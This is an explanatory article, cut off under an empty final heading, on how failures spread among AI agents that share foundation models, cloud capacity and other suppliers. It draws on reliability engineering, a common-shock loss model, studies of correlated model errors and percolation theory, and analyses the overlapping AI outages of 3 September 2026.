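# Modeling cascade risk among AI agents that share models and services

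## Agents, shared suppliers and the ways failures spread

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes actions through tools, with limited human involvement at each step. A business might use one to answer customers and issue refunds, or to write and test code overnight. Few organisations that run agents train the underlying model. Most rent access to a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which companies build many different products. The firms that sell this access often rent computing capacity themselves, sometimes from a competitor. An outage at one data centre can therefore stop the agents of an airline and a hospital at the same time, even if the two have no dealings with each other.

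A cascade is a sequence of failures in which earlier ones cause later ones, and cascade models describe mathematically how these sequences start and how far they spread. Engineers and economists developed most of the theory for power grids, banks and cloud computing, and few papers have applied it to agents. A theorem about grids holds for agents only to the extent that agents depend on their suppliers in the way the theorem assumes, which modelers have to check case by case.

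### The layers under an agent

An insurer's claims-handling agent depends on several layers. The top layer is the application, the insurer's own program, which holds the agent's instructions, tracks the claim's progress and determines what to call next. The application may send its requests to the model through a gateway, software or a service that passes them to one of several model providers. It also calls tools, such as a search over the policy database or a payment service. The foundation model runs on servers owned by its developer or a cloud company, in a data centre that needs electricity, cooling and a network connection. A provider is any organisation that supplies a model, computing capacity or a tool that others' agents call, so the cloud company and the model's developer are both providers.

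AI agents also depend on services outside this stack that are easy to forget. In *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, a note for the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, Tauschek (2026) tells companies to list what each important use of AI relies on, including the cloud region, the content delivery network, the domain name service (which turns a web address into a machine's address), the identity service that checks logins, the data store and the network path. Most of these have suppliers of their own. The insurer has contracts with perhaps three or four of the firms involved and may not know about the rest.

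Agents depend on the stack more than a chat window does. A person whose question fails can ask again, but Tauschek points out that a failed request from a long-running agent may represent minutes of work, several tool calls and partly completed changes. The claims agent, for example, may have sent the payment but lost access to the model before recording it.

### Needs and substitutes

A dependency graph is a network whose directed edges show which suppliers each party depends on. The effect of a supplier's failure also depends on whether another supplier can replace it, which the edges alone do not show. Reliability engineers therefore distinguish AND dependencies, where a party needs every supplier in a set, from OR dependencies, where any one of them is enough.

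Suppose the claims agent needs a gateway g, a payment tool t, and either of two models a and b. Let each letter equal 1 when the service works and 0 when it does not. Then

agent works = g × t × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)].

The product outside the bracket is the AND part, so the agent stops if any factor there is zero. The bracket is the OR part, which is zero only when both models are down. This form can express any combination of needs and substitutes, with one factor for each thing the agent needs.

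If the services fail independently of one another, the same formula works with probabilities in place of ones and zeros. Ten required services, each up 99.9% of the time, are all up about 99.0% of the time (0.999^10). Each service is down for just under nine hours a year, while an agent that needs all ten is down for about 87 hours. The number of calls matters as much as the number of services. An agent that makes fifty calls per task, each with a 0.1% chance of failing and no retries, completes all fifty about 95% of the time.

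Having a substitute supplier lowers the risk. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the uptimes that two companies reported over 90 days in 2026, 99.64% for OpenAI's ChatGPT and 99.4% for Anthropic's claude.ai. These figures are for chat products, and agents mostly use the models through a programming interface (API) with its own uptime record, but they give a rough sense of scale. If the two services fail independently, both are down at once 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or about eleven minutes a year.

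The assumption that failures are independent matters far more for substitutes than for required services. If ten required services always fail at the same moment, the agent is up 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.0% if they fail independently. Two substitutes that always fail at the same moment are no better than one. A shared supplier therefore does little harm when the agent needs every service (AND), but it removes the benefit of having substitutes when any one would do (OR), at least when measured by a single customer's hours of downtime.

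Shared suppliers are also hard for customers to see. In June 2025 Google Cloud copied a faulty quota policy around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company whose network carries and protects web traffic, lost several services too, because its data store Workers KV relied on outside storage that failed in the Google incident. According to Tauschek, the affected services included Workers AI, which runs AI models. A customer who had bought from both companies to be safe would have treated them as alternatives, an OR in the graph, but two layers down Cloudflare's services also needed the storage that failed, which made that dependency an AND.

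The ones and zeros are a simplification. A model provider that rents from five data centres and loses one keeps running with less capacity, so it turns some requests away or answers slowly. Modellers handle this either with a threshold (the provider works if at least k of its n sites work) or by weighting each edge by the share of capacity it carries.

### Silence and wrong answers

A service can fail by not answering or by answering wrongly. When a model provider is down, the application receives an error code or times out. Ordinary software can detect either event and respond by retrying, pausing the task, or switching to another provider (failover). Users complain within minutes, and the provider posts an incident with a start time.

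A wrong answer can arrive on time and in the proper format, and the application has no correct answer to compare it with. If a faulty model update makes a claims agent misread one clause of a policy, the agent pays or refuses claims on that reading until somebody audits the files. Automatic format checks don't catch this kind of error. Having a second agent review the first is a better check, but a weak one if both run on the same foundation model, because the reviewer may well misread the clause too.

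The OR between substitute providers in the dependency graph assumes that failures are detected. Failover starts on an error signal, so a substitute provider gives no protection against a fault that doesn't send one. Uptime figures also miss these faults, because a model that returns wrong answers all day without an error counts as available. The evidence about shared failures is therefore heavily weighted towards cases where a service stops responding.

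### Four explanations for failing together

When many agents or providers fail within a few hours, there are four broad explanations, and each leaves somewhat different traces.

In a common-cause failure, several parties fail together because something they all rely on failed. The parties need not have any contact with one another. Their failures should start at nearly the same time, they should share a supplier in the dependency graph, and they should recover after the supplier does.

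Contagion is a cascade in which a wrong output or a compromise passes from one agent to another. The order of failures should follow the paths by which agents exchange messages, documents or code, and agents that fail later should show the same faulty content as those that failed earlier.

In a shifted-load failure, one provider fails, and users and gateways move their requests to the others. This can overload a second provider if it has too little headroom, which is its spare capacity as a fraction of its normal load. The second provider then fails after a lag, with a surge in its traffic just before.

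The simplest explanation for overlapping faults is coincidence. Large services have faults often enough that some will overlap by chance. If so, each fault has a separate cause, and overlaps occur about as often as you would expect from multiplying their separate rates.

A second provider nearly always protects a company against coincidental failures, but it protects against a common cause only if the two providers do not share that cause. When failures spread through shifted load, backup providers are part of how they spread, because many companies switching to them at once can overload them.

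### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the most widely used AI services in the United States had overlapping outages: ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and SpaceXAI's Grok (SpaceXAI is the part of SpaceX that many reports still call xAI). Walker (2026) observed in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. The times below are in UTC and combine those in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Tauschek's note. Most of them originated on the companies' own status pages.

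| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | shortly after 17:00 | outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | first fix 15:17, resolved 16:55 | routing error; none for a second period of errors |
| Gemini (Google) | about 14:45 | about 15:15 | none; Google posted no incident |

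Gemini's row is the least certain of the four because it relies on user complaints and third-party monitoring. CircleID calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, but the start times it lists put Claude about seven minutes earlier. That gap is too small to establish which failed first, because status pages give the time when staff noticed errors or the start time they chose to assign.

Grok is the simplest case. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its compute centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". It is still unknown whether power, cooling, networking or software failed there. SpaceXAI's status page listed both its US East and US West APIs as affected. If the outage in Memphis brought down both, the two regions were not independent alternatives, despite their names.

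The evidence suggests but does not prove that Claude's partial outage originated at the same site. A spokesperson quoted in Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now* attributed it to an infrastructure issue but did not say whose infrastructure. In May 2026, however, Anthropic had agreed to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) locates in Memphis. Anthropic's announcement, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*, described this as all of the site's capacity and said it would "directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers". Anthropic therefore intended to use the machines at least partly to serve customers, so losing them could cause a partial outage like Claude's. The outages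 began seven minutes apart, which also fits.

This remains unsettled for two reasons. First, if Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running elsewhere, and a fault confined to Colossus 1 would not explain Grok's outage. A single fault would have to lie in something the SpaceX sites share, or in Colossus II. A fault in Colossus II is possible because Anthropic has access to capacity across both sites, according to the passage of SpaceX's stock market listing filing that Willison (2026) reproduces. Second, "compute partners" does not necessarily mean Anthropic. Evans (2026) reported in June that Google had also rented SpaceX capacity, for $920 million a month, and reckoned that well over half of xAI's computing capacity was by then rented out. A common cause is still the best-supported explanation of Claude's outage, though neither company has confirmed it.

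*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that the contract's price rose from $1.25 billion a month in the June terms to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery in Anthropic's filing of 26 October, with no exit before 2027. If capacity rises with price, that edge of the dependency graph will have more weight by the end of 2026 than it did in September.

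ChatGPT's case looks different. OpenAI attributed the outage to its own routing error, which began 80 minutes after Claude's trouble and which a fix ended 34 minutes later. Neither Xinhua nor Tauschek mentions any contract for OpenAI to rent capacity in Memphis, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cited an external cause for its outage in comments to WIRED. The big shared suppliers Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare also reported no major incident at the time. It is still conceivable that the two services share a dependency that no public status page covers.

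The 80-minute lag would be expected if users had moved to ChatGPT after Claude and Grok failed, and Tauschek raises shifted traffic and automated retries as a possibility. A routing error is not an obvious symptom of overload, though a surge can expose a routing fault that normal traffic would not. Shifted load is harder to dismiss as the cause of OpenAI's second period of errors, which OpenAI did not explain. Gemini's reported trouble ran from about 14:45 to 15:15, almost exactly the span of OpenAI's routing error and well after Claude and Grok had failed. ChatGPT users trying Gemini would produce that pattern, and so would a network fault between users and both services. Traffic figures from the providers would distinguish between these explanations, but none of the providers has published any.

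A rough calculation gives the chance that an OpenAI incident would overlap the trouble at Claude and Grok by coincidence. That trouble lasted about 3.6 hours. An OpenAI incident overlaps that window if it starts inside it, or starts earlier and is still running, so the expected number of overlaps is the hourly rate of OpenAI incidents multiplied by the sum of the window's length and the average incident length. *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026), from the outage-monitoring firm IsDown, lists 14 OpenAI incidents that month, totaling about 44.8 hours, or 3.2 hours each. The month had 744 hours, so the expected number is 14/744 × (3.6 + 3.2), or about 0.13, which corresponds to a 12% chance of at least one overlap. But all 14 of those incidents were minor, whereas the one in September affected fifteen components of ChatGPT and four of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Notebookcheck's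 uptime figure implies about eight hours of ChatGPT downtime in 90 days. If that downtime came as eight one-hour outages, the chance drops to about 2%.

A chance of between one in sixty and one in eight is unremarkable for a single morning, because there are many mornings on which such a coincidence could occur. Coincidence can therefore reasonably explain ChatGPT's failure that day, provided that Claude and Grok failed from a shared cause. Three unrelated failures would be much less likely. None of the companies has disclosed any contagion, in which a wrong output or a compromise passes between agents.

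The overlap may have mattered less to companies running agents than the headlines implied. Claude's and Grok's APIs were both affected, so an agent that used one as the backup for the other could have lost both. The faults listed for OpenAI were in ChatGPT and Codex, and the reports mention none in the API that other companies' agents use. An agent with OpenAI as its backup may have kept working through the morning, if the company had set up and tested the switch.

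### What a cascade model takes in and gives out

A cascade model computes how failures spread. Its inputs are a dependency graph, a rule for when a party fails given the state of its suppliers and neighbours, and an initial shock, which is the set of parties that fail first, usually drawn at random with stated probabilities. The modeller applies the rule to find which parties fail next, applies it again with those parties removed, and stops when a round adds no new failures.

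The rule for how failures spread can matter as much as the graph. In a graph of the Memphis centre, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, with edges from Claude and Grok to Memphis, the effect of a Memphis failure depends on that rule. If every edge is a strict AND, so that a service fails when any of its suppliers does, Claude and Grok fail and the cascade stops. If Claude needs only, say, 70% of its capacity and Memphis supplies a fifth, only Grok fails. If the users of a failed service also move to the surviving ones, and those have too little spare capacity, all four services can fail. The public record of 3 September does not show which rule is right, because the share of Claude's traffic that ran in Memphis and the spare capacity at OpenAI and Google are both unpublished.

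Repeating the calculation over many random shocks gives the model's output, a probability distribution over the number of parties that fail, from none to all. The average number of failures is the figure closest to an ordinary uptime statistic. Two dependency graphs can have the same average but differ by orders of magnitude in the probability that nearly all parties fail on the same day.

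## Failures that hit every dependent at once

If a thousand companies run agents on one foundation model and a faulty update makes it misread dates, all their agents start misreading dates on the same day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this kind of common-cause failure. The mathematical model shows whether losses per agent become more predictable as the number of agents grows, which an insurer might want to know.

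Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the monograph gives only their own views. They call it preliminary and chose its numerical parameters for illustration.

### Why numbers do not dilute a shared shock

In the model, each agent's loss has a shared part and a part of its own:

loss of agent k = M × B + ξ_k.

B equals 1 if the shared fault occurs, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. It takes the same value for every agent. M is the loss the fault causes each agent. The last term, ξ_k, is the loss from agent k's own mishaps, which are independent of other agents' mishaps and cause an average loss of μ.

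Now take the average over K agents. The shared part is identical in every term, so it comes through the averaging unchanged:

average loss = M × B + (ξ_1 + … + ξ_K)/K.

The second term approaches μ as K grows. If each agent's own losses have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/K, so quadrupling the number of agents halves the typical deviation from μ. The first term has variance M²p(1 − p), which does not depend on K. In a very large population, the average loss is therefore close to μ when the fault does not occur and close to M + μ when it does.

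To put a figure on the bad outcomes, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst few per cent of outcomes. A number τ marks where the bad tail begins, so τ = 0.95 means the worst 5%. According to their Theorem 2.4, if p is no larger than 1 − τ, the expected shortfall of the average loss approaches

M·p/(1 − τ) + μ

as the population grows. The reason is short. All the outcomes with a shared fault fall inside the bad tail, where they make up a fraction p/(1 − τ), and each of them adds M.

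Suppose M = 100, p = 0.01, μ = 1 and τ = 0.95. The expected loss per agent is 100 × 0.01 + 1 = 2. Among the worst 5% of outcomes, the shared fault occurs in one out of five, where the loss per agent is 101. In the other four, it is about 1. The average loss per agent across these worst outcomes is about 21, whether there are ten thousand agents or ten million.

In a population where each agent independently runs the same 1% risk of losing 100, the expected loss per agent is still 2. If the background loss stays fixed at 1, the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of outcomes is about 4.4 with 100 agents and about 2.2 with 10,000, and it keeps falling towards 2 as the population grows. A company with a single agent would notice no difference between the two populations, since its chance of losing 100 is 1% in both. The difference matters to whoever bears the total loss, such as an insurer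 or a bank with thousands of agents.

The theorem has a well-known precursor in finance, Oldrich Vasicek's one-factor model of credit losses. In that model, a borrower defaults when a combination of the general economy and personal luck falls below a threshold. Given the state of the economy, defaults are independent, so in a large enough loan book the luck averages out and the economy alone determines the losses. Nagaraj and Lee present Theorem 2.4 as the same result for agents that share a model. They also simulated up to 2,048 agents and got a shortfall of 0.752 where the formula gives 0.750, which checks only the algebra. The theorem holds for anything that fits its assumptions, but no one has measured M or p for agents. Nagaraj and Lee consider p especially hard to estimate, because a whole history may contain one such event or none.

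### When a shared exposure becomes a shared failure

The theorem also assumes that the fault hits the average agent at full strength. If only 30% of the agents are vulnerable, M effectively drops from 100 to 30, the expected loss drops to 1.3, and the shortfall drops from 21 to 7. The shortfall still does not shrink as the population grows, but the share of users that a fault reaches matters as much as how often faults occur.

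That share could be well below one. Some companies keep an older version of a model after an update. A fault may appear only on certain inputs or, like OpenAI's on 3 September, in only some of a provider's products.

How a company adapts a model may matter too. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested their component-sharing hypothesis, that systems with common components tend to fail the same people. They compared how often every system failed the same person with how often that would be expected if the errors were independent. In tests on tabular data such as credit records, systems trained on the same records generally shared more failures than systems trained on separate samples from the same source.

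Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results when systems shared a foundation model. For photographs of faces, the systems trained from scratch failed most alike. Systems built on the image model CLIP failed less alike, and least so when the researchers had retrained all of its weights. The researchers suspected that the models trained from scratch had all picked up quirks of one small dataset. On text, systems failed most alike when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. These 2022 classifiers were far weaker than the models behind today's agents, so the experiment is mostly of historical interest, but it is still a reason not to assume that everyone who builds on a model inherits all its mistakes. However, many companies that run agents leave the model's weights unchanged, which is closer to the case where failures on text were most alike.

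A security scare in October 2026 showed that many systems can be exposed to the same flaws without failing together. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. Five days later, the known successful attacks were against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, and nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

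One quiet week is weak evidence about p, because a shock with a probability of 1% will usually not happen. The PHP example is more useful for understanding timing, because each website runs its own copy of PHP and an attacker has to break into the sites one by one while their owners install the fix. When the provider of a hosted model changes its servers, every customer gets the change without that delay, as with Google's quota policy in June 2025. The common-shock model therefore suits a bad model update or an outage better than a flaw in a tool that companies install for themselves, unless attackers can automate the break-ins.

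The PHP flaws did cause some simultaneous losses, because organizations restricted their own sites in response. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access. If a serious flaw in a model became known, all of its customers might likewise pause their agents on the same afternoon.

### The common-cause share

A company with a backup provider most needs to know how often the backup fails at the same time as the primary. Reliability engineers have estimated this for redundant pumps and valves since the 1970s, when Karl Fleming proposed a simple method for nuclear reactors. His method splits a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that also affect its substitute. The common-cause share, β, is the fraction of all the component's failures that fall in the second group.

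Suppose two providers are each down a fraction q of the time. Then both are down for about

β·q + [(1 − β)·q]²

of the time. The first term is the common cause and the second is coincidence. With q = 0.5%, each provider is down for about 44 hours a year. If β is zero, both are down together for 13 minutes a year. If β is 1%, the figure is 39 minutes, and if β is 10%, it is over four and a half hours. Even a small β outweighs coincidence, because q is multiplied by β in one term and by roughly itself in the other. The assumption of independence can therefore be badly wrong even when nine failures in ten really are independent.

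Engineers assessing safety hardware often assume a β between 1% and 10%. Nothing guarantees that AI providers fall in that range, and estimating β from their outage records raises problems of its own. (Readers who turn to the sources should know that the symbol has other uses. Nagaraj and Lee write β for a branching ratio.)

Buying from separate suppliers does not make β zero, even if the suppliers never speak to each other. The classic evidence comes from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than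 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Programs can fail together even if none was copied from another, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. If 99% of inputs never cause trouble and each program has an even chance of failing on the remaining 1%, each program fails on 0.5% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.25%, which is a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent, and half of each program's failures are shared with the other.

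### Wrong answers that different models share

Foundation models have more in common than those students did, because their developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. A question that misleads one model may well mislead another, even when an outage at one model's provider would not affect the other's.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions have more options, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, though only by 2 to 7 percentage points after the researchers controlled for other features. More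 accurate models also agreed more. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

They also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms choose at random, almost every applicant gets at least one interview. When the firms ranked applicants with a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants got none, though some of those may have been candidates any sensible recruiter would reject. If every firm used the same model and the same job description, 75% would get none.

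The link with accuracy appears again in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, in which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, scored similarity as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

The chance term accounts for the way two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

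Two studies from 2026 found very different correlations between Claude and Gemini. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier research on human forecasters had typically found 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, while a cluster of weaker models averaged 0.90. The leaderboards show the reverse pattern. With only 62 tasks, the sampling error is large enough that a true correlation of 0.3 would be compatible with the 0.12 result.

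### Correlated compared with what?

All these comparisons depend on what independent models would have done. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, repeated the two leaderboard analyses with a different baseline. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the study by Kim and colleagues.) The earlier baselines allowed for how accurate each model was, or for random choice among wrong answers, but treated all questions as equally hard. Jo and colleagues added a difficulty for each question, using a standard method from educational testing:

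chance that model j gets question i right = Φ(a_i × θ_j + d_i).

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the question is, a_i is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The excess correlation is what remains after fitting this formula. On both leaderboards, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and the remaining correlation was slightly negative for some pairs.

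Goel and colleagues had already looked at difficulty and thought it explained little, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The two results are easier to reconcile given that Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model learned the same falsehood from the same web page, their method would classify a question about it as hard.

Their second experiment shows this. When they fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed uncorrelated, which is implausible for such closely related models. As they added models from other developers, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For HELM, they concluded that the data cannot settle whether the models are independent. On Hugging Face, they found that models clustered by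 developer, and concluded that some real excess agreement remains.

Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a company choosing a backup model. If both models get a hard invoice wrong, the payment goes wrong whether the cause was the invoice or the training data. The company can measure how often both models fail without a baseline, by testing them on tasks with known answers that resemble its own work. The baseline matters for explaining a shared failure and for predicting whether a different supplier's model would have avoided it.

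### Counting joint failures directly

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write that joint rate in terms of each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)].

When both models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, each repeats a fraction p + ρ(1 − p) of the other's errors. For outages, p is below 1%, so this fraction and β are both nearly equal to ρ. Wrong answers are more common, so more of the overlap is due to chance. At p = 20% and ρ = 0.36, each model repeats 49% of the other's errors. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this only to 41%.

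In one study, 15 open-weight models judged true and false claims, and simple classifiers called probes read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them but had little effect on the outcome that matters, how often both accepted the same false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

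*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similarly small gap between families among 15 commercial and open models from nine providers.

| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe type | 0.36 | 0.26 |
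| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe type | 0.42 | 0.35 |

A model's family may be a poor guide to how it fails. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried a measure based on the text models produce. They compressed pairs of answers that 38 models gave to open-ended prompts, reasoning that answers produced in similar ways compress better together. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmark families, although the association was modest (−0.22 on average). They left agents that use tools to future work. None of the error studies described here measured agents at work, where a mistake can carry over into later steps or a tool can expose it.

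Correlations between pairs also do not determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated. All three fail together a quarter of the time if four outcomes are equally likely: all three are wrong, or exactly one is, which could be any of the three. They never all fail together if the four equally likely outcomes are instead that none is wrong or that exactly two are, which could be any of the three pairs.

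Chen proved the general point and then measured the gap on 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, whereas a Vasicek-style one-factor model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them. This figure may be more relevant to agents, which rarely get a list of options.

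If the gap is real, a modeler who fits a one-factor model to pairs of AI models will underestimate how often all of them are wrong on the same day. Nagaraj and Lee's on-or-off shock at least allows for such days, but the modeler has to guess how likely they are.

Giving agents models with fully independent errors might not remove the risk they share. In another theorem, Nagaraj and Lee give every agent a different model and independent mishaps, but let each agent copy a fraction λ of the average behaviour of the others. Copying raises the average loss from μ to μ/(1 − λ). If λ is constant, the loss is higher but no less predictable in a large population. If agents copy each other more under stress, the average loss jumps when stress rises. With μ = 0.15 and λ rising from 0.1 to 0.6 in the worst 3% of conditions, the average loss goes from 0.17 to 0.38 for the whole population at once. Nagaraj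 and Lee call the rise in λ a conjecture, and they propose testing it by giving agents less time or conflicting information and measuring how much more they copy each other.

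## Percolation in networks that depend on each other

A common cause can make many systems fail in one step, but two systems that depend on each other can also fail in rounds, with each failure in one causing a few more in the other. Physicists model this with percolation, the study of how much of a network stays connected as nodes or edges disappear at random. Their best-known result is that two such networks can collapse suddenly after damage that either would survive alone.

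Papers on interdependent networks often introduce the idea with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. The power stations needed a communication network to control them, and that network's servers needed power from the stations. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), shows a simulated cascade on maps of the two systems. When one power station fails, four servers lose power. Three more servers then lose contact with the rest of the communication network, the power stations that rely on those servers shut down, and the failures spread to more than half of the system.

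The results below come from abstract networks, models of power grids and one laboratory experiment. None of them comes from AI agents.

### One random network

The model starts with a large number of nodes, with pairs joined at random until each node has k neighbours on average. Nodes are then deleted at random, so that a fraction p survives. (In the common-shock model, p was the probability of a fault.) If p is high enough, many of the survivors form a giant component, a connected part that holds a fixed share of all nodes however large the network is. The rest are in small fragments. Percolation models count a node as working only if it belongs to the giant component, on the reasoning that a telephone exchange cut off from the main network is of little use.

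Let P be the share of the original nodes that are in the giant component. A node belongs to it if the node survives and at least one of its neighbours connects it to the rest. In a random network, the chance that no neighbour does so is e^(−kP). Therefore

P = p(1 − e^(−kP)).

P = 0 always solves this equation. To see when there is another solution, suppose P is tiny. The bracket is then roughly kP, so the right-hand side is roughly pkP. If pk is above 1, a tiny connected part implies a larger one, and a giant component exists. If pk is below 1, the only solution is P = 0. The threshold is therefore p = 1/k. With k = 4, a giant component remains until three quarters of the nodes are gone, and it shrinks smoothly to zero as that point approaches.

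### Two networks that need each other

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) gave every node in network A one partner in network B. Each partner needs the other in order to work. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. Remove a random fraction 1 − p of A's nodes, along with their partners in B.
2. Find A's giant component. Every A node outside it fails, and so does its partner in B.
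3. Find the giant component of what remains of B. Every B node outside it fails, and so does its partner in A.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when a round adds no new failures.

The failures continue because the two networks are wired differently, so a node that is well connected in A may have only one link in B.

Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model with a long calculation. Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011) found a much shorter route to the same answer in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* A node now has to connect to the working part twice, once through A's links and once through B's, so the bracket appears twice:

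P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

For tiny P, the right-hand side is now roughly pk²P², which is far smaller than P itself. A tiny working part can therefore never sustain itself, however high p is. The working part is either large or absent, and it has to jump between the two. The jump comes at p = 2.4554/k, where the working part still makes up 1.2564/k of all nodes. With k = 4, the critical surviving fraction rises from 0.25 for one network to about 0.61 for two, and the working part drops from about 0.31 to zero. Solving both equations for k = 4 gives:

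| Nodes surviving the initial damage | Working, one network | Working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 0% |
| 26% | 2% | 0% |

The coupled networks do not look much worse than the single one until shortly before they collapse, so an operator who watched only the share of working nodes would have little warning.

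Buldyrev and colleagues' formulas also give the size of the working part after each round. If 60% of the nodes survive the initial damage, the break-up of A leaves 53%, the break-up of B leaves 43%, and the next three rounds leave 39%, 36% and 34%. By the eighth round, the loss per round falls to about 1.4 percentage points and the cascade seems to be dying out. The losses then grow again, and no working part remains after the fifteenth round.

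This slow phase lasts longer in larger networks. At the threshold, the average number of rounds grows as the fourth root of the number of nodes, so a network 10,000 times larger takes about ten times as many rounds. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* that a small repair during the slow phase might stop the collapse. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) analyses theoretically how long the phase lasts and how likely a collapse is to follow.

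### Why hubs stop helping

Many real networks have a few hubs, nodes with far more links than the rest. Hubs make a single network more robust to random failures, because these failures seldom hit hubs and the surviving hubs keep the other nodes connected. Theorists often study scale-free networks, in which the number of nodes with a given number of links falls off as a power of that number. If the exponent is between 2 and 3 and the network is very large, random failures have to remove practically every node before the giant component disappears.

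Buldyrev and colleagues proved that two such networks lose this protection when they depend on each other, and collapse once the surviving fraction of nodes falls below some threshold above zero. One reason is that nodes are paired at random, so a hub with a thousand links in A may depend on a node with one link in B and fail when that link is lost. The other is that, for a fixed average number of links, a network with some very well-connected nodes must have many poorly connected ones, which are easy to cut off. In simulations of coupled networks that all averaged four links per node, those with a wider spread in the number of links per node collapsed after less damage.

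Much of the harm comes from pairing nodes at random. Coupled networks are generally robust to random failures when hubs depend on hubs, according to research cited in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017). Big AI companies tend to rent computing from big suppliers, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, so random pairing probably exaggerates the weakness of the industry's hubs.

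### Looser coupling

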